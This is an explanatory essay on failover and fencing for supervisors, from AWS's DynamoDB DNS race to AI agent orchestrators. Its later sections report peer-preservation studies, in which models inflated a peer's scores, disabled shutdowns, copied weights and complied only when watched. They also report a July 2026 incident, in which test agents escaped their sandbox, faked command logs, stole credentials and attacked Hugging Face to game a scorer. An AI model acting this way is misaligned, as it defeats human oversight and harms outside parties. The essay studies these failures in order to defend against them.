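Programs connect to DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns an address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the software that keeps those addresses current. A Planner repeatedly writes new plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and an Enactor applies them. AWS ran three Enactors in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed.

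All three had the same authority at all times, so none was a standby. But an Enactor that falls far behind is in much the same position as a replaced primary that is still sending commands. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A picked up plan 110, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, 109, and began applying it to one address after another.
2. A ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and Enactor B applied plan 145 to every address.
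3. B started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. A finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced plan 145 with plan 110.
5. B's clean-up deleted plan 110 because it was so old.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia stopped resolving to any server. Deleting the active plan also left the records in a state where no Enactor could apply a new one, so engineers had to step in. They traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

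DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained in a talk why the Enactors couldn't repair the damage (automatic transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Each update also saved a pointer to the previous plan so that operators could roll back to it. When no previous plan existed, the software couldn't save the pointer, and the whole update failed. Many recovery tools also relied on the Enactor, which was stuck.

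### Why the freshness check failed

Enactor A checked only once, at the start, that its plan was newer. The result was correct then but out of date by the time the plan took effect.

The Enactors also used a lock so that two of them couldn't change the same address at once. According to Howard, A fell so far behind because it kept failing to get the lock and waited before each new attempt. The lock recorded who held it and when it would expire, but not which plan was newest, so when A finally got the lock, it was able to apply its outdated plan.

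*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), a blog post, reproduces the failure in TLA+, a language for describing a system so that software can search its possible sequences of steps. The model has one Planner and two Enactors. The failure couldn't occur when an Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterruptible step, but it appeared when these became three separate steps. Checking again just before the change would shorten the gap between the check and the change but wouldn't close it, so the two have to be a single step.

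AWS already had a mechanism that could probably do this. Every update began by deleting the lock record and recreating it, and if the record no longer had the expected value, the entire update failed. A second record could hold the current plan's number. Enactor A would then have tried to replace "109", found "145", and failed without changing anything. Howard doesn't say whether AWS fixed the bug this way.

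The clean-up step had no check of its own to prevent it from deleting a plan in use. With such a check, DynamoDB would have run on an old plan until the next update, which Howard says the system was designed to tolerate.

AWS later built a formal model too, and it confirmed that the original design was correct, but the software had drifted from that design over the years. The proofs behind PBFT and Simplex are limited in the same way because they cover a design, not the running code.

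### Automatic failovers that made things worse

Restoring DynamoDB didn't end the disruption. An AWS system manages the company's physical servers through leases, permissions that expire unless the system renews them. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been lapsing for more than two hours. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They had restored the leases by 5:28 a.m., partly by restarting machines to clear the queues.

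Newly started servers then went into service before their network connections were ready. They failed some health checks and passed others, and the extra work slowed the health-check system. This triggered automatic failovers that removed healthy capacity from service. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads traffic over many servers, can remove in such a failover.

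AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but a service that supplied account information began returning invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate users. The designers had planned only for that service to stop responding.

### Rules for handing over

GitHub's outage is a reason to confirm that the old primary is cut off before the new one starts work. This is difficult when nobody can reach the old primary, so it may have to cut itself off. In Uber's *Improving MySQL Cluster Uptime*, databases run in groups of three, and a server that loses contact with the majority leaves the group after one second. The other two can take over safely if they wait longer than that.

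A frozen server can't detect that one second has passed, however. etcd, a database that programs use to coordinate with one another, comes with an example in which a program pauses, loses its lease, and still tries to write when it resumes. The remedy is to number each holder's term and have the shared resource check the number. Hazelcast, which makes similar software, describes a case in which one client gets the lock with the number 1 and then freezes. A second client gets the lock with the number 2 and writes. When the first client resumes and tries to write with the number 1, the resource rejects the write. For more about the idea, Hazelcast refers readers to a paper on Google's Chubby system and to *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016).

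Numbering stops late commands to a shared resource, but the resource can reject number 1 only after it has received number 2. A new primary should therefore register its number with every resource before doing anything else. Numbering alone wouldn't have protected GitHub, because the isolated East Coast databases couldn't have received a new number during the break. A resource that is cut off in this way needs a time limit.

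Amazon's outage is a reason to check that a command is still current in the same step that applies it. LogAct does something similar by using the order of its log entries to reject intentions from an old Driver.

Both companies also decided to limit automatic takeover. A quick switch is reasonable when the standby has everything the primary had. If either side may have changes that the other lacks, a person should decide, because switching back may take a day. According to *"MySQL High Availability tools" followup, the missing piece*, Orchestrator can block further automatic failovers until someone acknowledges the last one, although a person can always force a switch. This block wouldn't have prevented the damage at GitHub, because the first switch caused it.

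### A replaced orchestrator and its workers

Neither outage involved AI agents, so applying these rules to agents is an inference. Suppose the software company replaces its orchestrator at 14:00. The release worker still has a credential for the deployment server and the old orchestrator's order to deploy version 2.4. Like Enactor A's plan, the order was valid when the worker checked it.

Stopping the old orchestrator doesn't cancel the work it has already assigned. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that work can continue through queued messages, scheduled jobs and credentials already passed to other agents. Two common protocols, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting them to one another, treat cancellation as a request, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

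The proposed solution is to end the old authority's term centrally and then install a fence everywhere an action can take effect. In a small test without real outside services, delayed actions still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that ended the term without fences. Fences rejected them in four other runs, including one after a restart. The result is encouraging but covers only a handful of scripted runs.

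At the company, the old orchestrator might hold term 7. A fixed program outside the agents' control would open term 8 for the standby and register it with the deployment server and every other tool. Each order and credential would carry the number of the term in which it was issued, and a sub-agent would inherit the term number of the agent that started it. When the release worker tried to deploy version 2.4 under term 7 at 14:05, the deployment server would reject the order because it had a newer term on record.

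The standby must check each open order before reissuing it, because relabelling them all as term 8 would let the bad release through. Zhu and Wang make an exception for work that a different, still valid authority supports. If an engineer had separately asked a worker to update the user manual, that work could continue.

Credentials need the same treatment, but *Always-On Agents* found almost no work on retiring a credential when the authority behind it lapses. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes a broker between agents and tools. Each time one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived credential. The broker also checks every tool call. Revoking a credential also revokes any credentials derived from it.

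This is harder when a tool checks credentials without contacting anyone. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation down such a chain largely unsolved and suggests limiting the number of uses, as SAGA's tokens do, because agents can do so much before a time limit expires. At two calls a second, an agent could make 600 more calls with a five-minute credential, but at most 20 with one limited to 20 calls. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers five-minute credentials workable for quick tasks, though renewing them adds delay.

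Short-lived credentials also create the risk that AWS ran into with its leases. If the broker fails for ten minutes, every agent's credential lapses, and they all request new ones when the broker recovers. The company should spread out the renewals and rehearse a full restart.

Some tools may not confirm that they have registered term 8. Zhu and Wang's procedure reports such a case as indeterminate, even after a timeout. The company could make the pause automatic but let the standby take charge by itself only if every tool has confirmed the new term and the standby's records are complete. Otherwise, an engineer should decide whether it takes over.

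The check at the deployment server could work even against a compromised orchestrator, as long as the orchestrator can't issue itself a higher number or reach the server by another route.

If engineers later clear the old orchestrator to resume control, they should treat its return as a new handover. It would get term 9, and its orders from term 7 would stay invalid. Before it started, they would also need to update its records with everything the standby had done, which could take much longer than the original switch.

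## Peer-preservation: whether one model will displace another

In the GitHub and Amazon outages, the software tried to carry out the switches and updates it was built for, but a language model acting as the standby supervisor might not try. In 2026, researchers found that models often protect another AI agent from shutdown without being asked, a behaviour they call peer-preservation. If the software company's standby did this, it would be compromised even without an attacker.

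A standby that does take over may still make the same mistakes as the primary. Whether it takes over and whether it repeats those mistakes both depend on what kind of component it is.

### Would the standby stop the primary?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper by Potter and colleagues, tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company and received an ordinary task. Doing the task honestly would lead to the shutdown or deletion of a second agent, its peer.

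A follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the six scenarios:

- In two of them, the model evaluated the peer. It either graded a year of the peer's financial results, which showed losses, or scored 20 of the peer's answers, which weren't good enough to pass. A bad result meant shutdown.
- Another used the same evaluation but gave the model access to a setting that controlled whether shutdowns happened at all.
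- In the fourth, the model had to shut down the peer itself if the peer failed. Some runs told the model that people were monitoring it, and others told it that nobody was.
- The last two were server clean-ups in which the peer's weights, the numbers that make up the model, were among the files due for deletion.

The model also read a record of 47 rounds of games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, that it had supposedly played with the peer. The record gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The games had nothing to do with the task, and no instruction mentioned protecting anyone.

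All eight models protected the peer in some runs. They gave it inflated scores, disabled the shutdown, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, or copied its weights to another server. They protected even uncooperative peers, but did so more often for cooperative ones. The highest rate for any combination of model and test was 99%, which is a poor guide to the typical rate.

How the researchers count also matters for failover. For inflated scores, they subtract the rate at which the model inflates scores when no shutdown is at stake. If a model inflated scores in 40 of 100 runs with the shutdown rule and 10 of 100 without it, the result would be 30%. When the model has to shut down the peer itself, they mainly measure how much more often it fails to do so when it believes nobody is monitoring it, excluding open refusals.

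This is a sensible way to measure deception, but a company choosing a standby needs to know how often the standby would leave the primary in charge. A model would score zero for deception if it never shut down its peer, whether monitored or not, or if it always refused openly.

Yang tested four models in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* and sorted their behaviour into strategic override, refusal on ethical grounds, and full compliance. A standby that overrides the company's decision and reports a compromised primary as healthy is the dangerous case. An open refusal is much better, because the company knows immediately that it needs another standby or an engineer.

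Yang also found that two models protected themselves far more often when they knew about a peer. The rate rose from 1% to 43% of runs for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. A primary that knows about its standby might therefore resist replacement more strongly, which is another reason to fence it without relying on its cooperation.

### What held up when others repeated the tests

An independent replication covered five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. In most scenarios, the models again protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones. The size of the effect was less stable. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

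The original team then retested Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup and didn't reproduce its own earlier numbers either. The replicators suspect that the provider had changed the model without changing its name. If so, a company's standby could behave differently in June than it did when tested in March, even if the company changed nothing. The company would have to repeat the test regularly and whenever it learns of an update.

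The replication also looked at what makes the behaviour stronger or weaker:

- In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected peers less than smaller ones, though not at every step up in size. The largest had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest.
- More reasoning before acting increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5.
- In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, later training barely changed the total but changed its form. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of complying only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%.

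The OLMo result is worrying for efforts to train out peer-preservation, because a model that complies only when monitored is harder to catch than one that copies a very large file. But the result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and a model that small is unlikely to be used as a supervisor.

In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and then justified going ahead, according to an AI classifier. Confusion about the instructions therefore doesn't seem to explain the behaviour.

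The problem has not clearly gone away in newer models. Kimi K3 also protected peers in the replication. The follow-up tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5 inside ordinary commercial coding tools, with 100 runs per scenario. In one published run, Gemini 3.1 Pro saved its peer's weights against the company's instructions and then cited the high trust score in its report to the user. There seem to be no published tests of peer-preservation in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

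### Loyalty, reluctance or role-play

One explanation is that models are loyal to other AIs. A standby with this loyalty would be a poor choice for replacing any AI supervisor, and would presumably be more willing to overrule a person. To test the explanation, the replicators replaced the peer with a human colleague who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how the models treated the AI and the human. This is decent evidence against a special loyalty to AIs, although being fired isn't quite equivalent to being shut down.

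The result fits better with a general reluctance to cause harm. Some models, especially the two Claude models, refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. The follow-up also includes a dilemma in which the model has room to save either the peer's weights or a human partner's important files. In some runs, the model moved other company files to make room for both.

If reluctance is the cause, a standby will hesitate over any replacement that looks like destroying someone. The company can make the replacement look less drastic by withdrawing the primary's credentials instead of deleting it, and an engineer can restore them if the alarm was false. Telling the standby which customers a bad release would hurt might also help. These are guesses, though. A compromised primary could also exploit the reluctance by pleading with the standby, so the primary shouldn't be able to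 send the standby messages.

The remaining explanation is role-play. Models were presumably trained on many stories in which machines rescue one another, and a test with a trusted companion and an approaching shutdown might lead a model to act one out. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that "the peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all" (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). That rules out an explicit request, but the test could still have contained a hint. A record of 47 friendly games has no obvious purpose in a server clean-up, so a model might infer that the record is supposed to matter.

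*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that models' resistance to their own shutdown depended on how clearly they were instructed to allow it and where the instruction appeared. Models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs even when explicitly told not to. A company therefore can't assume that a standby model will comply with a firm instruction in its system prompt.

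If models are playing a role in these tests, a standby might follow a dry technical order to take over, and the tests would overstate the danger. An attacker could still try to trigger the role-play by writing a dramatic scenario into a log that the standby reads.

General reluctance seems to be the best-supported explanation so far. Role-play is still possible because the version with a human colleague used much the same story as the one with an AI.

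None of the tests covered the case that matters most for failover, in which a model learns that its peer is working for an attacker. The peers were unprofitable, inaccurate or stored on an old server. A model that spares a weak peer may still stop a hijacked one. The company would have to test this itself by running a deliberately compromised primary in an isolated copy of its system. It could borrow variations from the follow-up, including ordinary chats instead of trust games, real company names instead of fictional ones, and a peer from another model family.

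### Working around a reluctant standby

Models inflate scores more when they know that a low score means shutdown. As a precaution, the company could have a model score the primary's recent decisions without showing it any names or mentioning any consequence. A fixed program would then withdraw the primary's credentials if the score fell below a threshold. The model might still guess what the score was for, but it would have less reason to inflate it.

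Whether the standby is hot or cold also matters here. A hot standby that has followed the primary through months of successful releases has a history much like the one with a trust score of 9.5, while a cold standby has no such history until someone gives it the log. This is another reason to start a standby with only the original task and the company's rules when a compromise is suspected.

A standby also needs a way to verify that an order to take over is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing whether agents obey an order to stop, inserts a shutdown request into a recorded task and gives the agent a way to check the request's signature. Agents that didn't stop gave reasons such as the importance of the task and doubts about the sender's authority. These tests concern an agent's own shutdown, but doubts about authority would be reasonable in a standby too. If a standby obeyed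 any "replace the primary" message, an attacker could trigger the takeover. A signature lets the standby reject false orders and gives it less reason to ignore real ones.

### When both supervisors make the same mistake

Suppose the standby is entirely willing. Reliability engineers have a simple formula for how much protection it adds. Let p be the probability that a supervisor fails, and let β be the share of failures whose cause affects both supervisors at once. Then

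P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.05 and β = 0.3, this gives

0.3 × 0.05 + (0.7 × 0.05)² = 0.015 + 0.0012 ≈ 1.6%.

If all failures were independent, the probability of a double failure would be 0.05² = 0.25%, so the shared causes make one about 6.5 times as likely.

Shared causes also limit what further backups can achieve. Adding a third supervisor exposed to the same causes would only reduce the risk of a complete failure from 1.6% to 1.5%. With two supervisors, halving each one's failure rate would reduce the risk to 0.8%, while reducing β from 0.3 to 0.05 would reduce it to 0.5% without making either supervisor more reliable.

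The formula describes accidents. If every successful attack works on both supervisors, β is 1 and the standby adds no protection against attacks.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as engineers had hoped. They ran 27 programs, which students had written separately from the same specification, on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

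Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on a leaderboard with 71 models. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. More accurate models agreed more in their errors. Coming from the same company made surprisingly little difference, raising agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard after adjusting for accuracy.

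A supervisor judges other models' work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses and measured how strongly their errors were correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, yet their average error correlation was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

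Across the six leading models in the study, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. Buying the standby from a different company would therefore not have reduced shared errors in this test.

Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, reduced the correlation to 0.07. The small models were right only about 66% of the time, however. To see what this means for a standby, let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

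P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Dividing by p₁ gives the chance that the standby is wrong about a case that the primary got wrong. With Hossain and colleagues' average figures and a leading model as the primary, the options compare as follows:

| Standby | Wrong overall | Wrong when the primary is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good model with independent errors | 8% | 8% |
| A leading model from another company | 8% | About 60% |
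| A small open-weight model | 34% | About 45% |

The small model is slightly better at catching the primary's mistakes, but it would make about four times as many of its own if it were in charge. It could be useful for raising alarms if something else confirms them, but it would be a bad replacement. Its advantage probably comes from the difference in ability rather than from being open-weight, so a large open-weight model might share more of the leading models' errors.

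Adding more models doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Together they gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The best single model did about as well as the whole group, and did better than the group on two similar sets of questions.

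*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports roughly the same result with 32 models, which provided only about two independent votes. In groups of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with ones ranked 15th or lower made the errors more varied and raised the group's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Some of the strongest models had been duplicating one another. This method helps with a panel that votes, but a single standby has no other models to outvote its mistakes.

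A company could measure the correlation between its supervisors, but a low correlation wouldn't prove that they are safe. Hossain and colleagues changed the correct answers on some questions so that a group of judges with a shared bias would be wrong together. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so they looked more independent even though their majority decisions had become less reliable. An attacker who targeted one shared weakness might produce the same pattern.

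All of these studies measure unintentional errors in judging text. They don't show how often an attack that works on one model also works on another, so the correlation under attack could be higher or lower.

### What the standby should be made of

The easiest remedy to buy is a model from a different family. It protects against an outage at one provider, a bad update, or an attack tailored to one model. It does much less against ordinary errors of judgement, and it may fail to stop the primary just as often. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, argue on theoretical grounds that AI supervisors can inherit the biases of the agents they check. They recommend giving each supervisor different sources of evidence and separate authority. As with voting supervisors, using different information probably helps more than using a different model family.

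A fixed program has no relationship with the primary, and no text can persuade it to leave the primary in control. Like the simple controller in Simplex, it can be small enough for engineers to verify. It can hold the system in a safe state by withdrawing the primary's credentials, pausing the workers and keeping the old version running, but it can't replace the supervisor's judgement in reviewing a patch or planning the next release. It can also fail for the same reason as the AI supervisor if both depend on the same administrator's laptop or cloud account.

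A careful engineer may add something to oversight that another model can't. Li and colleagues found that their 32 models together matched the spread of human answers only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would, though the comparison favours people because human answers were the standard. But the engineer is slower, may be asleep, and may have learned to trust a primary that has worked well for a year. If the engineer reads only the primary's own explanation of what happened, the primary could mislead both the engineer and the standby.

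It makes sense for the software company to divide the work. The fixed program stops the primary as soon as there is credible evidence against it. An engineer then decides whether the alarm was justified and which saved state to trust. A second AI supervisor starts work only after that, with fresh instructions and no messages from the first. The second supervisor never has to decide whether to stop the first, so its reluctance to do so matters much less. It might still approve the same bad patch, so the engineer should review that patch first. Releases have to wait until the engineer responds, even if that takes half an hour.

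Some systems can't wait that long. If the agents were defending a network during an attack, a half-hour pause could be worse than a doubtful takeover, and an AI standby might have to act alone. In that case, the company should know from its own recent tests how often the standby model stops a compromised primary, including when the standby believes nobody is monitoring it.

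## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: who took over when oversight failed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were compromised in the sense that they pursued their own goal, cheating on the test, instead of their operator's, though no outside attacker directed them. OpenAI had alarms, on-call staff and the power to switch the agents off, but Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access. OpenAI started shutting down the tests six days later.

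Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. It covers about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning but not OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so what is known about the alarms comes mainly from OpenAI.

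### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents all fetched software from the same package server. Agents discovered they could leave messages for one another there, and flaws in the server let them reach the internet.

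Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents therefore looked for a way to trick the program that scored the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how this scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check their records for cheating, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

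OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
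|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves the first note asking other agents for a file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the package server, and around this time an OpenAI team notices the messages and the forbidden access |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator rights on the server. An alarm goes off, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity brings the server down. Staff find the break-in, rebuild the server and restart the tests |
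| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents extract the first secrets from a Hugging Face server |
| July 11, 16:07 | They run their first command on one |
| July 12, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, for unknown reasons |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alarm at OpenAI reports unusual activity on its own systems |
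| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. When they reported the credentials, they learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

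### Why the alarms didn't stop the agents

OpenAI had left out some layers of oversight by design. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the reviewing model that checks risky actions in OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later ran that model on records from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the result preliminary, and it already knew what to look for when it ran the test.

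No one was routinely monitoring the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, either. OpenAI had used AI monitors to read it mainly in internal coding work. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating, but Wijk and colleagues did not check it.

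The alarms that did go off had little effect. OpenAI mentions no action after the team's observation in late May. On June 27, the on-call staff traced a scan of the internal network to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. They still advised against stopping the test. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but signs of hacking may look normal during a hacking test.

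On July 5, staff found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. On-call staff had seen the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about it or its significance. The repairs fixed the known flaw in the server but didn't change the agents' behaviour. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on July 8, about three hours after the earliest runs in Wijk and colleagues' records.

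Erasing the old messages could not undo what the main model had learned. It had been in training while agents were using the first board, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of unauthorised cooperation. So a fresh copy of the same model isn't necessarily a clean standby, even with an empty memory.

On July 19, staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets and taken full control of a machine that ran the package server. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent tried to disable the tool, but the credentials could have given the agents a way to compromise their supervisor.

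Deception played a smaller part. Agents developed a way to make their records show one command while another ran, and about 7% of the records contained such fakes. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Agents that did reason about hiding from people would be harder to catch.

The agents could also have reported one another. In the records, only three to six considered alerting a person, and none tried. Some saw no way to do it, and at least one decided it wasn't its job. This is a bad sign for systems like DRAMA, in which agents monitor their peers, if they are meant to notice misconduct as well as crashes. A reporting channel and an instruction to use it might help.

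Neither account describes a standby authority, such as a second team or a fixed program, that could have taken over when the on-call staff made the wrong decision. These tests also had no AI supervisor for the agents to compromise. The incident is therefore strong evidence about agents that work against their operator, but it doesn't test failover from a compromised supervisor.

### Late monitoring and powers without a named owner

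In June 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, described weaknesses of this kind. They applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a model of a typical AI developer, which they based on public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* summarises the analysis.

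One weakness is that monitoring happens after the work is done. At OpenAI, a model reviewed about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but only about 30 minutes after a session ended. At Anthropic, human reviewers read roughly 30 summaries a week, and a warning could arrive after the company had accepted the code.

A 30-minute delay is reasonable for a ten-minute session, but many ExploitGym agents ran for days. If OpenAI had used the same arrangement there, an agent that started on July 10 and ran for two days would first have been reviewed on July 12, a day after the attack began. The 99.9% figure also covered only coding, so it gave no protection in the research environment where the agents broke out.

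The analysis also found nobody identified in the public record as having the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. One named role can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is finished, but no named role can withdraw it. A California law requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the researchers couldn't identify who does this either.

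Someone inside each company may well have these powers, but a standby needs to know who that is, and so does a company under attack from another company's agents. The on-call staff's decision on June 27 shows what can go wrong when a shutdown depends on advice, though OpenAI hasn't said publicly who could have overruled them.

The researchers say human reviewers also tend to accept an agent's own explanation of its work. Wijk and colleagues ran into the same problem with an AI reviewer. The records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse them. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking label, and the reviewing model's summary didn't make clear that the change was malicious. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the reviewing model lied, but they couldn't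 rule that out.

The Oxford and SaferAI analysis is limited because it relies on public descriptions and because one of its methods assumes that problems arise from people doing their best under pressure. That assumption does not hold when an agent is trying to defeat its controls, as happened a few weeks later.

### What OpenAI promised

After the incident, OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and tests of its most advanced models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. Its other main changes concern who must act and how quickly:

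- The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
- If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- If nobody answers the page, a program will stop the test automatically. OpenAI was still building this in August.
- A new tool, also unfinished then, will stop every run of a given test or type of agent across the company.
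- A new procedure will specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

Under the 30-minute limits, the pause on July 19 would have come by 13:03, even if notification and the decision had each taken the full half hour. The agents did not read the stored secrets until 14:43 or take over the machine until 15:59.

It is less clear that the new rules would have changed the outcome on June 27. The automatic stop acts when staff don't respond to an alert, but they did respond. They could also have called the alert false because the test was meant to involve hacking. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that must trigger a response, including unauthorised contact between agents. A strict list would help more in a case like this than alerting staff faster.

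For severe alerts, OpenAI could also let either the security team or the alignment team, which studies whether models do what people intend, pause a test on its own, and require both to agree before the test continues. Each team would then serve as a backup if the other misjudged the alert.

### Stopping a whole fleet

Stopping the leading agents on July 11 would not have been enough to end the attack. Wijk and colleagues identified 11 main coordinators, all of which had stopped by early on July 12. An outside process that killed many agents at once probably stopped most of them, but nobody has identified it. Activity fell sharply, but that evening the remaining agents joined Hugging Face's private network, and early the next day they downloaded the company's private source code. Another agent became an important coordinator on July 13.

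The agents had also become fairly good at handovers. Ten hours after one agent started the main board, it met another with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It sent a file of its findings to the newcomer, which then assigned work to hundreds of agents. In another case, an agent responsible for a shared file went silent. A teammate announced a countdown, got no objection and uploaded a backup. When the first agent returned, it thanked its teammate and left the file alone.

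This handover worked without fencing because both agents cooperated. Other handovers went badly, and one agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. Still, an operator who removes a coordinator should expect another agent to take its place.

In more conventional systems, the danger is that sub-agents keep running after the orchestrator that launched them stops. Reid and colleagues propose three remedies: recursive shutdown, time limits and population caps. The incident shows where each would fall short.

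Recursive shutdown relies on each agent to pass on the order to stop. Suppose an orchestrator has three workers and each worker has four helpers. Stopping only the orchestrator leaves 15 agents running, while a recursive shutdown reaches all of them. If one worker is compromised and ignores the order, that worker and its four helpers keep running. The software that runs the agents should therefore keep its own list of which agent launched which and stop each agent directly.

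Even a perfect list of that kind would have missed most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's test software, not their coordinators, had started them as separate runs. The right response was to stop the whole test, as OpenAI's planned tool would do. The list of models also has to be complete. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29.

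A time limit stops orphaned agents without anyone having to find them. If each agent may run for one hour, an orphan lasts at most an hour, unless it can launch a replacement with a new one-hour limit. A sub-agent should therefore get only the time its parent has left.

But time limits don't remove what agents leave behind. On July 19, agents running a different model found a signing key and other material from the earlier attack in the package server's storage and used them to make themselves administrators again. The original agents could all have been gone by then. An operator who ends a run must also clear the shared storage and replace any key the agents could have copied.

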